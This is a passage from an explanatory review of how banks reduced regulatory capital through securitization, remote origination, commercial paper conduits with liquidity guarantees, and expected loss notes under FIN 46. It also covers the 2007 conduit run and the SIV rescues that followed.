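The capital requirement was far lower, however. Because the bank had not sold the loans, its support counted as a "direct credit substitute", in effect a guarantee of somebody else's debt, rather than as recourse. The bank therefore needed capital of 8 per cent of the amount guaranteed, instead of a dollar for each dollar. If the vehicle made $100 of loans and the bank promised to cover the first $20 of losses, it needed $1.60 of capital. If it had sold the same loans and kept the same $20 of risk, it would have needed $8. For $4 of support,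 it needed 32 cents, compared with $4 if it had sold the loans.

An 8 per cent capital charge suits a guarantee that is as risky as an ordinary loan. A promise to cover the first $20 of losses on a $100 pool of loans is riskier than $20 of ordinary loans, but both carried the same charge. If 3 per cent of borrowers' debts go bad, a bank with $20 of ordinary loans loses 60 cents. A bank that made the promise loses $3, five times as much, because it covers the bad loans in the whole pool.

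Nearly all programmes that funded loans with commercial paper used remote origination, and banks relied heavily on these programmes in the years before the 2007 crisis.

### Support that did not count as a guarantee

A bank could also protect investors without giving a guarantee. Jackson and colleagues call this indirect credit enhancement, and it was especially useful for credit cards, where customers constantly repay old borrowing and take out more.

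In their example, the bank sells $100 of credit card debt to a vehicle. Outside investors fund $40. The bank funds $58 on equal terms with them, and another $2 that absorbs losses first. As customers repay, the vehicle normally uses the investors' share of the money to buy new card debt. The contract may contain an early-amortisation clause that stops this reinvestment if the debt starts to perform badly. The investors then get their money back as customers repay, and the bank has to fund any new borrowing itself. A fast-payout clause repays the investors faster by giving them more than their proportional share of repayments.

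Investors can thus leave while the debts are getting worse, and the bank is left with more of them. Because the bank has not promised to cover a particular sum, there is no guarantee against which a supervisor can require capital. Investors often accepted these clauses in place of ordinary guarantees. This reduced the capital the bank had to hold against the debts it had sold, in some cases to zero.

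The interest that borrowers paid also protected investors, because it usually exceeded what the vehicle needed to cover its running costs and pay investors. The bank collected the surplus, and defaults reduced it before investors lost anything. US regulators generally did treat the recorded value of this surplus as recourse, but that value was small compared with the size of the deals.

### The effect on reported capital ratios

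The appendix to the review compares these structures for a bank with $200 of loans and a $2 reserve for expected losses. Deposits provide $176 of its funding and shareholders provide $22. The bank's Tier 1 ratio counts only the $22 of equity, while its total ratio also counts the $2 reserve. In each case after the first, outside investors provide $40, and the bank has correspondingly fewer deposits.

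| What the bank does | Tier 1 ratio | Total ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps all $200 of loans | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Sells $40 of loans and keeps none of their risk | 13.8% | 15.0% |
| Sells $42 of loans and keeps a $2 first-loss piece | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Has the vehicle make $42 of loans and provides the same $2 of support | 13.8% | 15.0% |

In the third case, the bank in effect subtracts the $2 from its total capital. It then divides the remaining $22 by the $158 of loans it still has, which gives a ratio of 13.9 per cent. The credit-card arrangement with a $2 first-loss piece produces the same ratios.

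A bank that uses remote origination reports exactly the same capital ratios as one that makes a clean sale. Yet it still bears the first $2 of losses on a $42 pool of loans, about 4.8 per cent of the pool, while the bank that made the clean sale has passed on all the risk of the $40 of loans it sold. At 8 per cent, keeping the $42 of loans on the bank's own balance sheet would have required $3.36 of capital. With a first-loss piece the requirement is $2, and with remote origination it is 16 cents.

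### Structuring costs and the 1998 estimate

A bank had to pay for the legal and administrative work of setting up and running these deals, so it went ahead only if it expected to save more on funding than it spent. Suppose equity costs a bank 10 percentage points a year more than debt, and a deal frees $4 of equity for every $100 of loans. The bank then saves $200,000 a year on a $50 million pool and $4 million a year on a $1 billion pool. If the arrangements cost $1 million a year whatever the size of the pool, only the larger deal is worth doing.

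Jones expected structuring costs to fall as banks gained practice and did more deals. Jackson and colleagues saw this happening and thought new kinds of contract would speed it up. A credit derivative let a bank pay someone else to bear the risk of a loan without selling the loan and upsetting the customer. Deals using these contracts were substantially cheaper to arrange, so more banks could afford capital arbitrage. Even a bank well above the minimum capital ratio might use it, since a higher ratio let the bank absorb more losses before its supervisor demanded new equity.

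Outsiders could not measure the practice from published accounts, or even from most banks' reports to their regulators, so Federal Reserve staff roughly estimated its size at the ten largest US bank groups. As of March 1998, programmes sponsored by these groups had more than $200 billion of securities and commercial paper outstanding, excluding anything backed by mortgages. This averaged more than 12 per cent of the groups' risk-weighted assets, or more than 25 per cent of their risk-weighted loans. For several groups, the figures approached 25 and 50 per cent respectively.

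At the full charge, banks would have needed $16 billion of capital to hold $200 billion of corporate or consumer loans. They saved less than that because they still needed some capital for the support they gave, an amount the estimate does not include. Banks also often securitized loans for reasons unrelated to capital. But the staff left out cherry-picking through loan sales, privately placed deals and arbitrage through credit derivatives. The estimate therefore shows that the business was large enough to distort the biggest banks' ratios, but not how much it distorted them.

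Research on whether capital rules led banks to make riskier loans was weaker still. Furlong's study of 98 large US bank groups, discussed by Jackson and colleagues, found that the riskiness of their assets doubled after the United States introduced minimum ratios in 1981, but that it rose just as much at banks that already had plenty of capital. Sheldon's study of 219 banks in several countries from 1987 to 1994 found little sign that the Accord had increased risk. Neither study properly controlled for other influences.

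### Arbitrage as a safety valve

Greenspan did not want to stop all capital arbitrage. He called it a safety valve where the capital charge was far above the real risk. If a bank estimates that a very safe loan needs capital equal to 1 per cent of its value and the rule requires 8 per cent, the bank may be unable to earn an acceptable return and may stop making such loans. If equity costs 10 percentage points more than debt, the required capital adds 80 cents a year to the cost of a $100 loan, compared with 10 cents at the bank's own estimate. Securitizing these loans allows the bank to keep making them. Jones also defended arbitrage on these grounds.

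The defence applies only where the capital charge is too high, and banks have no reason to correct a charge that is too low. They move loans off their balance sheets when 8 per cent is more capital than the loans need, and keep the loans that need more. Greenspan warned that, in the extreme, a bank would be left only with loans that needed more than 8 per cent. A bank that estimated it needed 15 per cent could hold 12 per cent, and its supervisors would probably still class it as well capitalised. Jones warned that arbitrage would gradually undermine the standard.

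Jones and Mingo did not object to arbitrage that corrected an excessive charge, but they objected to arbitrage that lowered the overall standard of safety. They conceded that supervisors often found it hard to tell the two apart, partly because they could see so little of what happened off the balance sheet. In the example of the safe and risky loans, the bank does both at once. It corrects an excessive charge on its safe loans but leaves itself short of capital for the rest. A supervisor who examined only the sale would see a sensible correction and miss the shortfall in the bank as a whole.

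### Closing one route at a time

US regulators understood the gap between recourse and guarantees early on. In May 1994 they proposed to treat a first-loss guarantee like recourse, which would have removed most of the advantage of remote origination. They also proposed to reduce the charge for small amounts of recourse, as Congress was about to require. The bank regulators put the reduction into effect in 1995. They proposed new versions of the guarantee rule in 1997 and 2000, but did not adopt a final rule until November 2001. By then they said openly that guarantees and recourse could carry identical risk. For deals made before 2002, banks could delay any increase in their capital requirement until the end of that year.

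The regulators had also proposed in 2000 requiring banks to hold capital against credit-card debts and similar loans sold under an early-amortisation clause. They left this out of the final rule, so that capital requirement did not apply to such clauses, a form of support that did not count as a guarantee.

Jones doubted that such restrictions could succeed unless the capital measure itself moved closer to the actual risk. As long as a bank believes a loan needs 1 per cent capital and the rule requires 8, it has a reason to look for another legal form each time regulators restrict one. Greenspan similarly thought that adding "more and more layers of arbitrary regulation" would be counterproductive.

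A better measure was hard to design. In 1999 the Basel Committee proposed basing the weights for companies on credit ratings. According to *Bank Capital Regulation in Contemporary Banking Theory* (Santos 2000), the weight would be 20 per cent for companies rated AA or better, 150 per cent for those rated below B−, and 100 per cent for all others, including those without a rating. A $100 loan would thus need $1.60 of capital if the borrower was rated AA and $8 if it was rated just below, and a loan to a very weak company would need less capital if the company had no rating. Santos argued more generally that a small number of rating categories would reduce the incentive for arbitrage but not remove it, since loans within each category would still differ in risk.

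Jones and Mingo favoured using the banks' own risk models because they saw no other long-term solution. They acknowledged that most banks had only a few years of data on how their loans had performed, and generally did not test their loss estimates against actual losses. For almost identical lines of credit, one bank's estimate of the risk could be ten times another's.

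## Bank-sponsored commercial paper conduits before and during the 2007 crisis

In November 2001 US regulators raised the capital a bank had to hold if it guaranteed a conduit's first losses. Banks still needed no capital for liquidity support, a promise to supply cash if the conduit could not borrow. By July 2007 most of a $1.3 trillion market depended on liquidity support. When investors stopped lending to many of the conduits that August, the banks had to buy the conduits' assets at full price even as those assets lost value.

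In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) studied nearly every bank-sponsored commercial paper conduit that operated between 2001 and 2009, and concluded that avoiding capital requirements was an important reason for setting them up.

### How a conduit worked

A conduit bought assets that typically matured in three to five years and paid for them by selling commercial paper that matured in 30 days or less. A conduit that funded a four-year asset with 30-day paper had to replace its borrowing nearly 50 times before the asset matured, each time repaying the old paper with money from the new. If investors refused to buy new paper, the conduit could not repay the old paper from its own cash.

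According to Arteta, Carey and colleagues in *Revenge of the Steamroller*, a conduit had no employees or offices. Its sponsor, usually a large bank, managed it and received most of the income left after interest and running costs. The main buyers of its commercial paper were money market funds, which the law restricts to highly rated securities. To earn the top rating, a conduit held assets rated AAA or of similar quality, and its sponsor promised to repay investors if the conduit could not.

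Multi-seller conduits bought short-term debts, such as unpaid customer invoices, from many companies, and banks often used them to lend to their own clients. They had $651 billion of commercial paper outstanding in mid-2007. Credit-arbitrage conduits had $418 billion. They bought securities, mostly backed by mortgages and other loans, and earned the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. The largest conduit, Grampian Funding, belonged to the British bank HBOS and had $38 billion of paper outstanding. It held mainly AAA-rated American assets, of which home mortgages were the largest group.

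### The four guarantees

Sponsors made four kinds of promise to investors, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Guarantee | When the sponsor had to pay | Paper in January 2007 |
|---|---|---:|
| Credit | Whatever happened to the assets | $160 billion (13%) |
| Liquidity | Unless the assets were already in default | $753 billion (61%) |
| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit could first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | $231 billion (19%) |
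| Structured investment vehicle (SIV) | As for liquidity, but for only part of the vehicle's debts | $93 billion (7%) |

A delay in repayment made extendible notes riskier because the assets had more time to default before the sponsor had to pay. In the 2010 version of their study, Acharya and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of a SIV's debts were guaranteed.

US regulators required banks to hold as much capital for a credit guarantee as for owning the assets. They reasoned that other guarantees, such as liquidity guarantees, protected investors only against a shortage of cash, and required no capital for them until 2004. A credit guarantee on $100 of company loans therefore required $8 of capital, while a liquidity guarantee on the same loans required none before 2004 and 80 cents afterward. Most European countries had similar rules.

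Investors wanted protection against losses, and banks wanted a guarantee that regulators would not treat as such protection. The definition of default met both needs. Most sponsors defined default on rated assets as a downgrade below investment grade. For unrated assets, it was usually a rise in late payments above a set level. Both normally happened slowly, whereas the paper matured quickly. Outstanding paper had a median maturity of 28 days, and most new paper matured overnight.

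Suppose a conduit paid $100 for an AAA-rated bond. Mortgage losses then reduce the bond's price to $80, and the rating agencies lower its rating to A. An investor whose paper matures next week does not renew. The conduit cannot raise $100 by selling the bond, but the bond's rating is still well above the level that counts as default, so the bank has to buy it for $100. The bank has lost $20, and will lose more if the bond's borrowers stop paying. The investor would have lost money only if the bond had fallen below investment grade before the paper matured.

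Banks that gave their conduits liquidity guarantees typically also gave a credit guarantee covering 5 to 10 per cent of the assets. They needed capital for that part, so they saved 90 to 95 per cent of the capital requirement rather than all of it.

Not every sponsor accepted that its liquidity support covered losses. In its 2007 annual report, Citigroup wrote that it had agreed to buy assets from its multi-seller conduits at face value unless the assets had defaulted. It said this was not credit support, because the agreement generally excluded impaired assets and allowed for repricing. Citigroup had some grounds for that view, because the customers who sold assets to these conduits also supplied protection against losses, such as extra collateral. Losses beyond that protection fell first on outside holders of a thin layer of notes and then on Citigroup. A bank that had filled its conduit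 with mortgage securities usually had no customer to absorb losses ahead of it.

### How much the largest sponsors had at stake

The market doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it was larger than the market for US Treasury bills. Commercial banks sponsored about 74 per cent of the paper. Acharya and colleagues compared the ten largest bank sponsors' conduits in January 2007 with their Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' equity. They also calculated how much capital each bank would have needed at the full 8 per cent:

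| Sponsor | Paper ($bn) | Tier 1 capital ($bn) | Paper as share of capital | Capital at 8% ($bn) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Citigroup | 92.7 | 90.9 | 102% | 7.4 |
| ABN Amro | 68.6 | 31.2 | 220% | 5.5 |
| Bank of America | 45.7 | 91.1 | 50% | 3.7 |
| HBOS | 43.9 | 44.0 | 100% | 3.5 |
| JP Morgan | 42.7 | 81.1 | 53% | 3.4 |
| HSBC | 39.4 | 87.8 | 45% | 3.2 |
| Deutsche Bank | 38.7 | 31.0 | 125% | 3.1 |
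| Société Générale | 38.6 | 29.4 | 131% | 3.1 |
| Barclays | 33.1 | 45.2 | 73% | 2.6 |
| Rabobank | 30.7 | 34.8 | 88% | 2.5 |

For the 30 largest sponsors, the full capital charge would have been $69 billion, or 6 per cent of their Tier 1 capital. This figure probably overstates the capital they saved, because it applies a 100 per cent risk weight to every asset, while the 1988 Accord gave home mortgages a 50 per cent weight.

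Some banks were far more exposed than average. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had conduits about ten times the size of its capital, so a 10 per cent loss on the conduits' assets would have wiped out that capital.

### Whether banks with less capital sponsored more

If banks used conduits to save capital, banks with the least spare capital should have used them most. To test this, Acharya and colleagues collected yearly figures from 2000 to 2006 for 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion of assets. They measured a bank's exposure as its conduits' commercial paper divided by its equity. Exposure averaged 25.2 per cent for liquidity-guaranteed paper and 1.8 per cent for credit-guaranteed paper.

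A bank's regulatory capital ratio is a poor guide to how short of capital it is, because moving loans into a conduit raises the ratio. Acharya and colleagues therefore used both the regulatory ratio (Tier 1 capital divided by risk-weighted assets) and the leverage ratio (equity divided by total assets). They thought the leverage ratio was more informative because banks did not manage it to satisfy regulators, and because most capital arbitrage reduces risk-weighted assets without reducing total assets.

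Their regression, for bank *i* in year *t*, was:

Exposure(*i,t*) = a(*i*) + d(*t*) + b × Capital ratio(*i,t*) + c × Controls(*i,t*) + error

The term a(*i*) removes lasting differences between banks, and d(*t*) removes changes that affected all banks in the same year. The controls were the bank's size, its profitability, and its mix of loans, deposits and short-term debt. The coefficient b gives the change in exposure that accompanies a one-point rise in the capital ratio. These are the estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

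| Capital measure | Liquidity-guaranteed paper | Credit-guaranteed paper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tier 1 regulatory ratio | −1.57 (1.23) | 0.47 (0.41) |
| Leverage ratio | −4.02 (1.90) | −0.93 (0.59) |

Only the −4.02 coefficient is statistically significant. It implies that a bank with a leverage ratio 2.6 points higher, a typical difference between banks in the sample, would have about 10.4 points less exposure to liquidity-guaranteed conduits, a reduction equal to 40 per cent of the average exposure. The relationship remained significant in four other versions of the regression. The weak result for the regulatory ratio also fits the arbitrage explanation, since arbitrage would have kept that ratio looking healthy.

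Credit-guaranteed conduits gave investors nearly the same protection but saved the bank no capital. If banks with little equity had simply wanted more assets, they should have sponsored more of these conduits as well. The regressions showed no significant evidence that they did.

Part of the main result may be arithmetic, however. Exposure is paper divided by equity, and the leverage ratio is equity divided by assets, so a bank that raised equity without changing its conduits would show a higher leverage ratio and a lower exposure, whatever its motives. At the sample averages, raising equity from 5.4 to 8.0 per cent of assets would by itself reduce exposure from 25.2 to 17.0 per cent, a fall of 8.2 points, compared with the 10.4 that the regression implies. The arithmetic effect in the regression could be smaller or larger than this estimate, but it is unlikely to be zero.

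The comparison with credit-guaranteed conduits does not remove this doubt. Banks sponsored so few of them that the study could not show that the true effect was close to zero. The estimate of −0.93 implies that a 2.6-point rise in the leverage ratio would reduce exposure by 2.4 points, which is more than the average exposure of 1.8 points.

The banks' choice of guarantee is better evidence. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, mainly used liquidity guarantees, while credit guarantees were more common among institutions under other capital rules. Commercial banks' use of liquidity guarantees rose sharply after US regulators confirmed the low capital charge in 2004, with no similar rise among other sponsors. Banks in Spain and Portugal, which had to hold full capital, sponsored no conduits.

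### How strong the capital motive was

Banks earned very little from conduits. Deutsche Bank reported €6 million of fees on commitments of €6.3 billion, and Bank of New York Mellon $3 million on $3.2 billion, or about 0.1 per cent a year each. If equity cost a bank 5 percentage points a year more than short-term debt, as Acharya and colleagues assumed, an 8 per cent equity requirement would have added 0.4 per cent of assets to a conduit's annual cost, about four times the fees. They concluded that a full capital charge would most probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits at all.

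This calculation relies on income reported by two banks, and conduits could bring in other revenue. Citigroup, for example, also charged its customers for arranging each transaction. But a conduit would have needed four times the reported income to break even with full capital.

*The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements* (Manela 2016) describes a different approach, which Manela developed with Roni Kisin. They studied 18 US banks that had given liquidity guarantees to conduits and together held about half of the country's bank assets. A bank should use conduits until the cost of moving another dollar of assets into them equals the value of the capital it saves, so what banks paid to use conduits indicates how much they were willing to pay to avoid capital requirements. Kisin and Manela measured that cost mainly by the extra interest on conduits' paper compared with paper issued directly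 by financial companies.

By their estimate, a requirement one percentage point higher would have cost the banks only $220 million a year combined. For the average bank this was $14 million, or 0.4 per cent of its profits. Manela points out that complying may have been cheap because the rules were so easy to avoid, so these figures don't necessarily mean the motive was weak. If equity is expensive, a low cost of compliance suggests that banks were meeting the rules without adding much equity. Even on cautious assumptions, regulators would have had to raise the requirement by 10 points to increase banks' real capital by one point.

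Arteta and colleagues challenge the capital explanation more directly, at least for credit-arbitrage vehicles. They compared large banks that did and did not sponsor these vehicles, and found no evidence that the difference in capital treatment between Europe and the United States affected which banks became sponsors. Government ownership or control mattered much more, and many of the sponsors were German state-owned banks. Banks with better pay practices were less likely to sponsor the vehicles, and banks without a large shareholder were more likely to.

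They suggest that some managers accepted a small risk of disaster in return for steady income because shareholders could not easily see the risk. Government support may also have encouraged this. A bank with little equity gains most from an expected rescue, because its shareholders have less to lose. Low equity could therefore lead a bank to sponsor conduits even if the capital rules gave it no advantage, which could also explain the −4.02. Arteta and colleagues found only weak evidence for this effect in the earlier version of their study, though the abstract of the version published in 2020 lists government safety nets among the factors associated with sponsorship.

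The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Acharya and colleagues studied all conduits, while Arteta and colleagues left out multi-seller ones, which banks often used for ordinary lending. Arteta and colleagues accept that banks moved some lending into conduits to escape capital requirements, but doubt that the same motive led banks to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of mortgage and other securities.

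Acharya and colleagues warned in 2010 that their evidence on how conduits performed came after the event. Bank managers might have ignored the risks because of poor risk management, weak governance or a focus on short-term profit. Overall, the evidence explains why banks chose liquidity guarantees better than it explains why they wanted the assets. A manager who underestimated the risk of mortgage securities would still have preferred the guarantee that needed less capital.

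### The run that began on 9 August 2007

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on conduits' overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the federal funds rate, the rate at which US banks lend to each other overnight. Many investors declined to renew their paper, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. The remaining investors lent for shorter periods, cutting the average maturity from 32 days to 15.

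This was a run much like one on a bank, in which each lender tries to withdraw before the others. Acharya and colleagues used records of individual sales of paper to see which conduits lost the most funding. Their estimates for the four months before and after 9 August imply that a typical conduit with a liquidity guarantee lost about a fifth of its paper, while a typical SIV or conduit with extendible notes lost about 60 per cent. Liquidity-guaranteed and credit-guaranteed conduits did not differ significantly in the amount of paper or the interest they paid.

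Investors thus treated liquidity guarantees as about as good as credit guarantees, although regulators had required a tenth as much capital for them, or none. The weaker guarantees may not have caused all of the larger falls, since conduits with those guarantees were also more likely to hold asset-backed securities. After the researchers controlled for types of asset and sponsor, the larger falls remained, but much of the difference in interest rates disappeared. Schroth, Suarez and Taylor (2012), in *Dynamic Debt Runs and Financial Fragility*, modelled the same crisis and found that the value of a conduit's assets, how easily it could sell them and how much it had borrowed affected runs more than the strength of its guarantee did.

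### Who bore the losses

Very few investors lost money. Acharya and colleagues followed the paper outstanding in July 2007 until the end of 2008, using announcements by the rating agency Moody's. If they found no statement that a closed conduit had repaid its investors, they counted it as a default, so their figures may be too high. They then estimated sponsors' losses by assuming that conduit assets had lost either 5 or 15 per cent of their value:

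| Guarantee | Paper in July 2007 ($bn) | Share in default by end of 2008 | Sponsors' loss at 5% ($bn) | Sponsors' loss at 15% ($bn) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Credit | 204 | 0% | 10.2 | 30.6 |
| Liquidity | 844 | 0% | 42.2 | 126.6 |
| Extendible notes | 243 | 7.4% | 11.3 | 33.8 |
| SIV | 104 | 16.6% | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| All | 1,396 | 2.5% | 68.0 | 204.1 |

On the same assumptions, outside investors lost between $1.7 billion and $5.2 billion. The researchers say commercial banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion, but in their breakdown, conduits sponsored by commercial banks account for $51.5 billion to $154.4 billion of that. Other sponsors often bought guarantees from larger financial institutions, so banks may also have borne some of the remaining losses.

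The loss rates are assumptions, because conduits did not publish their losses. The main evidence for them came from the US bank State Street, which reported an after-tax loss of $3.7 billion on $21.8 billion of conduit assets, or about 22.6 per cent before tax. Acharya and colleagues chose lower rates because many conduits held safer assets than the subprime mortgages at the centre of the crisis. Even 5 per cent may be too high for multi-seller conduits, which accounted for nearly half of all the paper. Arteta and colleagues report that few of them became deeply distressed. The repayment record gives much firmer evidence than the dollar estimates do that banks, rather than investors, bore the risk.

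Share prices support this conclusion. Acharya and colleagues compared 88 banks over the three days from 8 to 10 August 2007. A bank whose conduits equalled its equity, as Citigroup's roughly did, returned 1.1 percentage points less than an otherwise similar bank with no conduits. Over all of August, the gap was 2.3 points. Conduit size had no significant relationship with returns in any month from January to July, so the banks with large conduits had not already been doing worse.

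The guarantees ruined some banks. Sachsen Landesbank could not honour its guarantees and needed a bailout on 17 August, eight days after the run began.

### Rescues without a legal duty

Liquidity guarantees were at least written into contracts, so a supervisor could have found Citigroup's exposure by reading them. In some of its deals, Citigroup had promised to fund mortgage-backed vehicles if they could not sell commercial paper below a set interest rate. These promises covered about $25 billion of paper, and Citigroup thought at the time that it was unlikely ever to have to keep them. After rates jumped in July 2007, it began buying the paper without waiting for a formal demand, and by the end of the year it owned all $25 billion.

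Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) were harder to classify. A SIV funded itself with commercial paper, longer-term notes and junior notes. The junior notes amounted to 4 to 8 per cent of its debts and absorbed the first losses. The SIV had to start selling its assets if their market value fell too far. The sponsor did not guarantee the assets, and the SIV bought backup credit for only part of its debts. Formally, outside investors had taken on most of the risk. Yet according to Arteta and colleagues, banks rescued almost all the SIVs they had sponsored, usually by buying all the assets or adding new ones.

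Citigroup managed seven SIVs, which had $83 billion of assets at the end of September 2007. In its *Form 10-Q* (2007) for that quarter, Citigroup told investors that it had no contractual obligation to give the SIVs liquidity or guarantees and owned none of their equity. It had nevertheless made $10 billion of credit available to them on commercial terms, and they had drawn $7.6 billion by the end of October. Citigroup added that it "will not take actions that will require the Company to consolidate the SIVs".

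About five weeks later, in a press release dated 13 December, *Citi Commits Support Facility for Citi-Advised SIVs* (2007), Citigroup promised to support the SIVs' senior debt, meaning the commercial paper and the longer-term notes. That commitment obliged it to consolidate all seven SIVs. At the end of December they added $58.5 billion of assets and an equal amount of liabilities to its accounts, not counting the cancellation of sums that Citigroup and the SIVs owed each other.

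Citigroup gave two immediate reasons for rescuing its SIVs: Moody's and Standard & Poor's were considering whether to downgrade their senior debt, and the SIVs' usual funding markets were drying up. HSBC and the German bank WestLB had already rescued theirs, according to the New York Sun's *Citigroup To Bail Out Its Seven SIVs*. Some investors thought sponsors should support their SIVs. The Connecticut State Treasurer (2007), Denise Nappier, welcomed Citigroup's decision to take responsibility for SIVs "it has promoted" and said it made the state's investments safer.

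The rescue also looked affordable. The SIVs had already cut their assets, excluding cash, from $87 billion in August to $49 billion, and nearly all the remaining assets were rated AAA or AA. Holders of junior notes then worth $2.5 billion would take the first losses. Citigroup expected to lend little or nothing under the new commitment and estimated that consolidation would reduce its Tier 1 ratio by only 0.16 percentage points. Protecting its reputation with investors may have been worth more to the bank than avoiding that reduction. Arteta and colleagues suggest that sponsors might have acted differently if they had foreseen how severe the crisis would become.

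In October 2007 a supervisor who counted only contractual support would have found at most $10 billion of exposure to Citigroup's seven SIVs. Counting all the SIVs' assets would have come closer to the exposure Citigroup eventually took on, but it would have required the bank to hold capital against a rescue it was still free to refuse. Not all SIVs were rescued, and 16.6 per cent of SIV paper defaulted.

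## The 2003 consolidation rule and how conduits stayed outside it

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, first responded to Enron in February 2002, when it voted to raise the minimum outside equity in a special-purpose entity from 3 to 10 per cent. *Enron Inspires Accounting Changes* (Day, 2002) reported that the higher minimum would cover existing entities as well as new ones, and that sponsors would have until fiscal 2003 to meet it or consolidate the entities.

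Even then, a sponsor could have guaranteed the other 90 per cent of an entity's funding and borne nearly all the risk of a severe loss while keeping the debt out of its accounts.

By July 2002, when FASB (2002) announced a draft rule, the board had added a substance test. Ron Lott, the project manager, explained the reasoning in Accounting Today's *FASB proposes SPE interpretation*. Sponsors often designed these entities so that the people with votes had little money at risk, while the organisation really in control had no votes. Lott thought nobody would let people without financial risk run an entity, so the board looked for whoever bore the risk. The draft also treated employees' interests as their employer's, which would have made it much harder for Enron to argue that Chewco was independent because a junior employee ran it.

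FASB issued the final rule in January 2003 as Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46). Several large banks asked exactly when they had to consolidate, and in December the board issued a revision, FIN 46R.

### Who had to consolidate

Whoever holds most of the votes in an ordinary company consolidates it. This rule works badly for special-purpose entities, according to the SEC staff's *Report and Recommendations Pursuant to Section 401(c) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2005), because sponsors often fix all of an entity's important activities when they create it and leave the voters little to decide.

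FIN 46 therefore created a category called the variable interest entity. This is an entity whose shareholders have put in too little money for it to finance itself without further support, or who lack the usual powers, risks and rewards of owners. The party that must consolidate it is the primary beneficiary. Henry Phillips, an accountant at Deloitte interviewed by Martin (2004), in *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing*, set out the order of the test:

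1. If one party bears more than half of the entity's expected losses, that party consolidates.
2. If nobody does, a party entitled to more than half of the expected gains consolidates.
3. If nobody has a majority of either, nobody consolidates.

A bank that sponsored a conduit usually guaranteed the conduit's commercial paper and took most of its income, so the bank looked like the primary beneficiary on both counts. According to Cheney's *Post-Enron rules on SPEs could wallop Wall Street*, Credit Suisse First Boston expected the rule to bring $379 billion of assets onto the balance sheets of 138 large US companies. Citigroup alone might have to add $55 billion.

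But whether a bank had to consolidate a conduit depended on expected losses, which are an average. Acharya and colleagues explain expected losses as the chance of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs. Conduits held highly rated assets that had rarely defaulted, so their expected losses were tiny. A bank could pay someone else to bear most of those expected losses and still keep the risk of a disaster.

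### How an expected loss note worked

Suppose a vehicle has $10 billion of assets and expected losses of $10 million. It sells an outside investor a $20 million note that absorbs the first $20 million of losses. The sponsoring bank has guaranteed the rest. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Outcome over the life of the assets | Chance | Total loss | Outsider's loss | Sponsor's loss |
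|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No losses | 599 in 1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ordinary losses | 400 in 1,000 | $20 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 million | $20 million | $1,980 million |
| Average | | $10 million | $8.02 million | $1.98 million |

The outsider bears 80 per cent of the average loss, so it is the primary beneficiary and must consolidate a $10 billion vehicle. The bank consolidates none of it, even though in a crisis the bank loses 99 times as much as the outsider.

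(FIN 46R used a more complicated formula, which counted only the amount by which each outcome fell short of the average. On that formula the vehicle's expected losses come to about $6 million, and the outsider still bears well over half of them.)

The result depends heavily on the chance of a crisis. If that chance were 5 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the average loss would be $18 million. The sponsor would bear $9.9 million of that and would have to consolidate the conduit. A dozen years of records without a crisis cannot show which probability is right.

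Mellon, a US bank, ran into this difficulty with a conduit that had $1.2 billion of assets. Jonathan Widich, who managed the conduit, told CFO magazine that it had never come close to a loss in 12 years, but that the accountants would not accept an estimate of zero. His team assumed that every downgraded asset would default, then simulated thousands of combinations of defaults and losses. Mellon's auditors accepted the resulting estimate, which was below 0.1 per cent of the assets, or less than $1.2 million.

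Notes this small cost conduits little. In CFO's example, a conduit with expected losses of 0.2 per cent pays the note's buyer 25 per cent a year. On $100 million of assets, this adds $50,000 a year to its costs, or 0.05 per cent of assets. Holding the full 8 per cent capital requirement against the same assets would have cost the bank $400,000 a year, if equity cost 5 percentage points more than debt. The buyers were often hedge funds, according to GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle*. Acharya and colleagues cite an industry group's estimate that the notes amounted to only 0.1 per cent of conduit assets.

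The sponsor had to repeat the calculation after certain events, such as the conduit's purchase of new assets. *Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits* (2007), guidance for accountants issued during that year's crisis, warned sponsors not to dismiss the turmoil as an anomaly. Sponsors had to use the market's view of likely defaults even if they thought it was wrong. They also had to consider whether they had an incentive to rescue a conduit when no contract required it, and whether they had done so before. A bank could therefore have to consolidate a conduit, or sell a larger note, after the danger had become obvious and when investors were least willing to help.

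### The restructurings

Banks had two other ways to avoid consolidation, but CFO reported that neither was really workable. The companies that had sold assets to a conduit could take them back onto their own balance sheets, which few were willing to do. Alternatively, three or more banks could merge their conduits so that no bank bore a majority of the losses or received a majority of the gains. None of them would then have had to consolidate, but each would have been exposed to its competitors' customers.

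Most large US sponsors chose expected loss notes. Citigroup restructured two large conduits in 2003 and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet, according to Acharya and colleagues. They put the two conduits' paper at $93 billion, but that is also their total for all of Citigroup's conduits in January 2007. *Market weighs impact of FIN 46*, in Asset Securitization Report, gives a total of $56 billion for Citigroup, which is probably closer to the 2003 figure.

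Bank of America's largest conduit issued notes in October 2003, and this took $8 billion of assets off the bank's balance sheet. In 2004 the bank ran $45.4 billion of unconsolidated conduits and $7.7 billion of consolidated ones, so about 86 per cent of the total stayed off its balance sheet.

*Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes* (Bens and Monahan, 2008) shows that North American banks carried out costly restructurings to avoid consolidating their conduits. Bens and Monahan identified 13 banks that reported doing so. They also found that the volume of conduit paper began to fall when FASB first proposed the rule, mainly because North American banks cut back. The rule thus had some effect on how much conduit business banks did, as well as on how they reported it.

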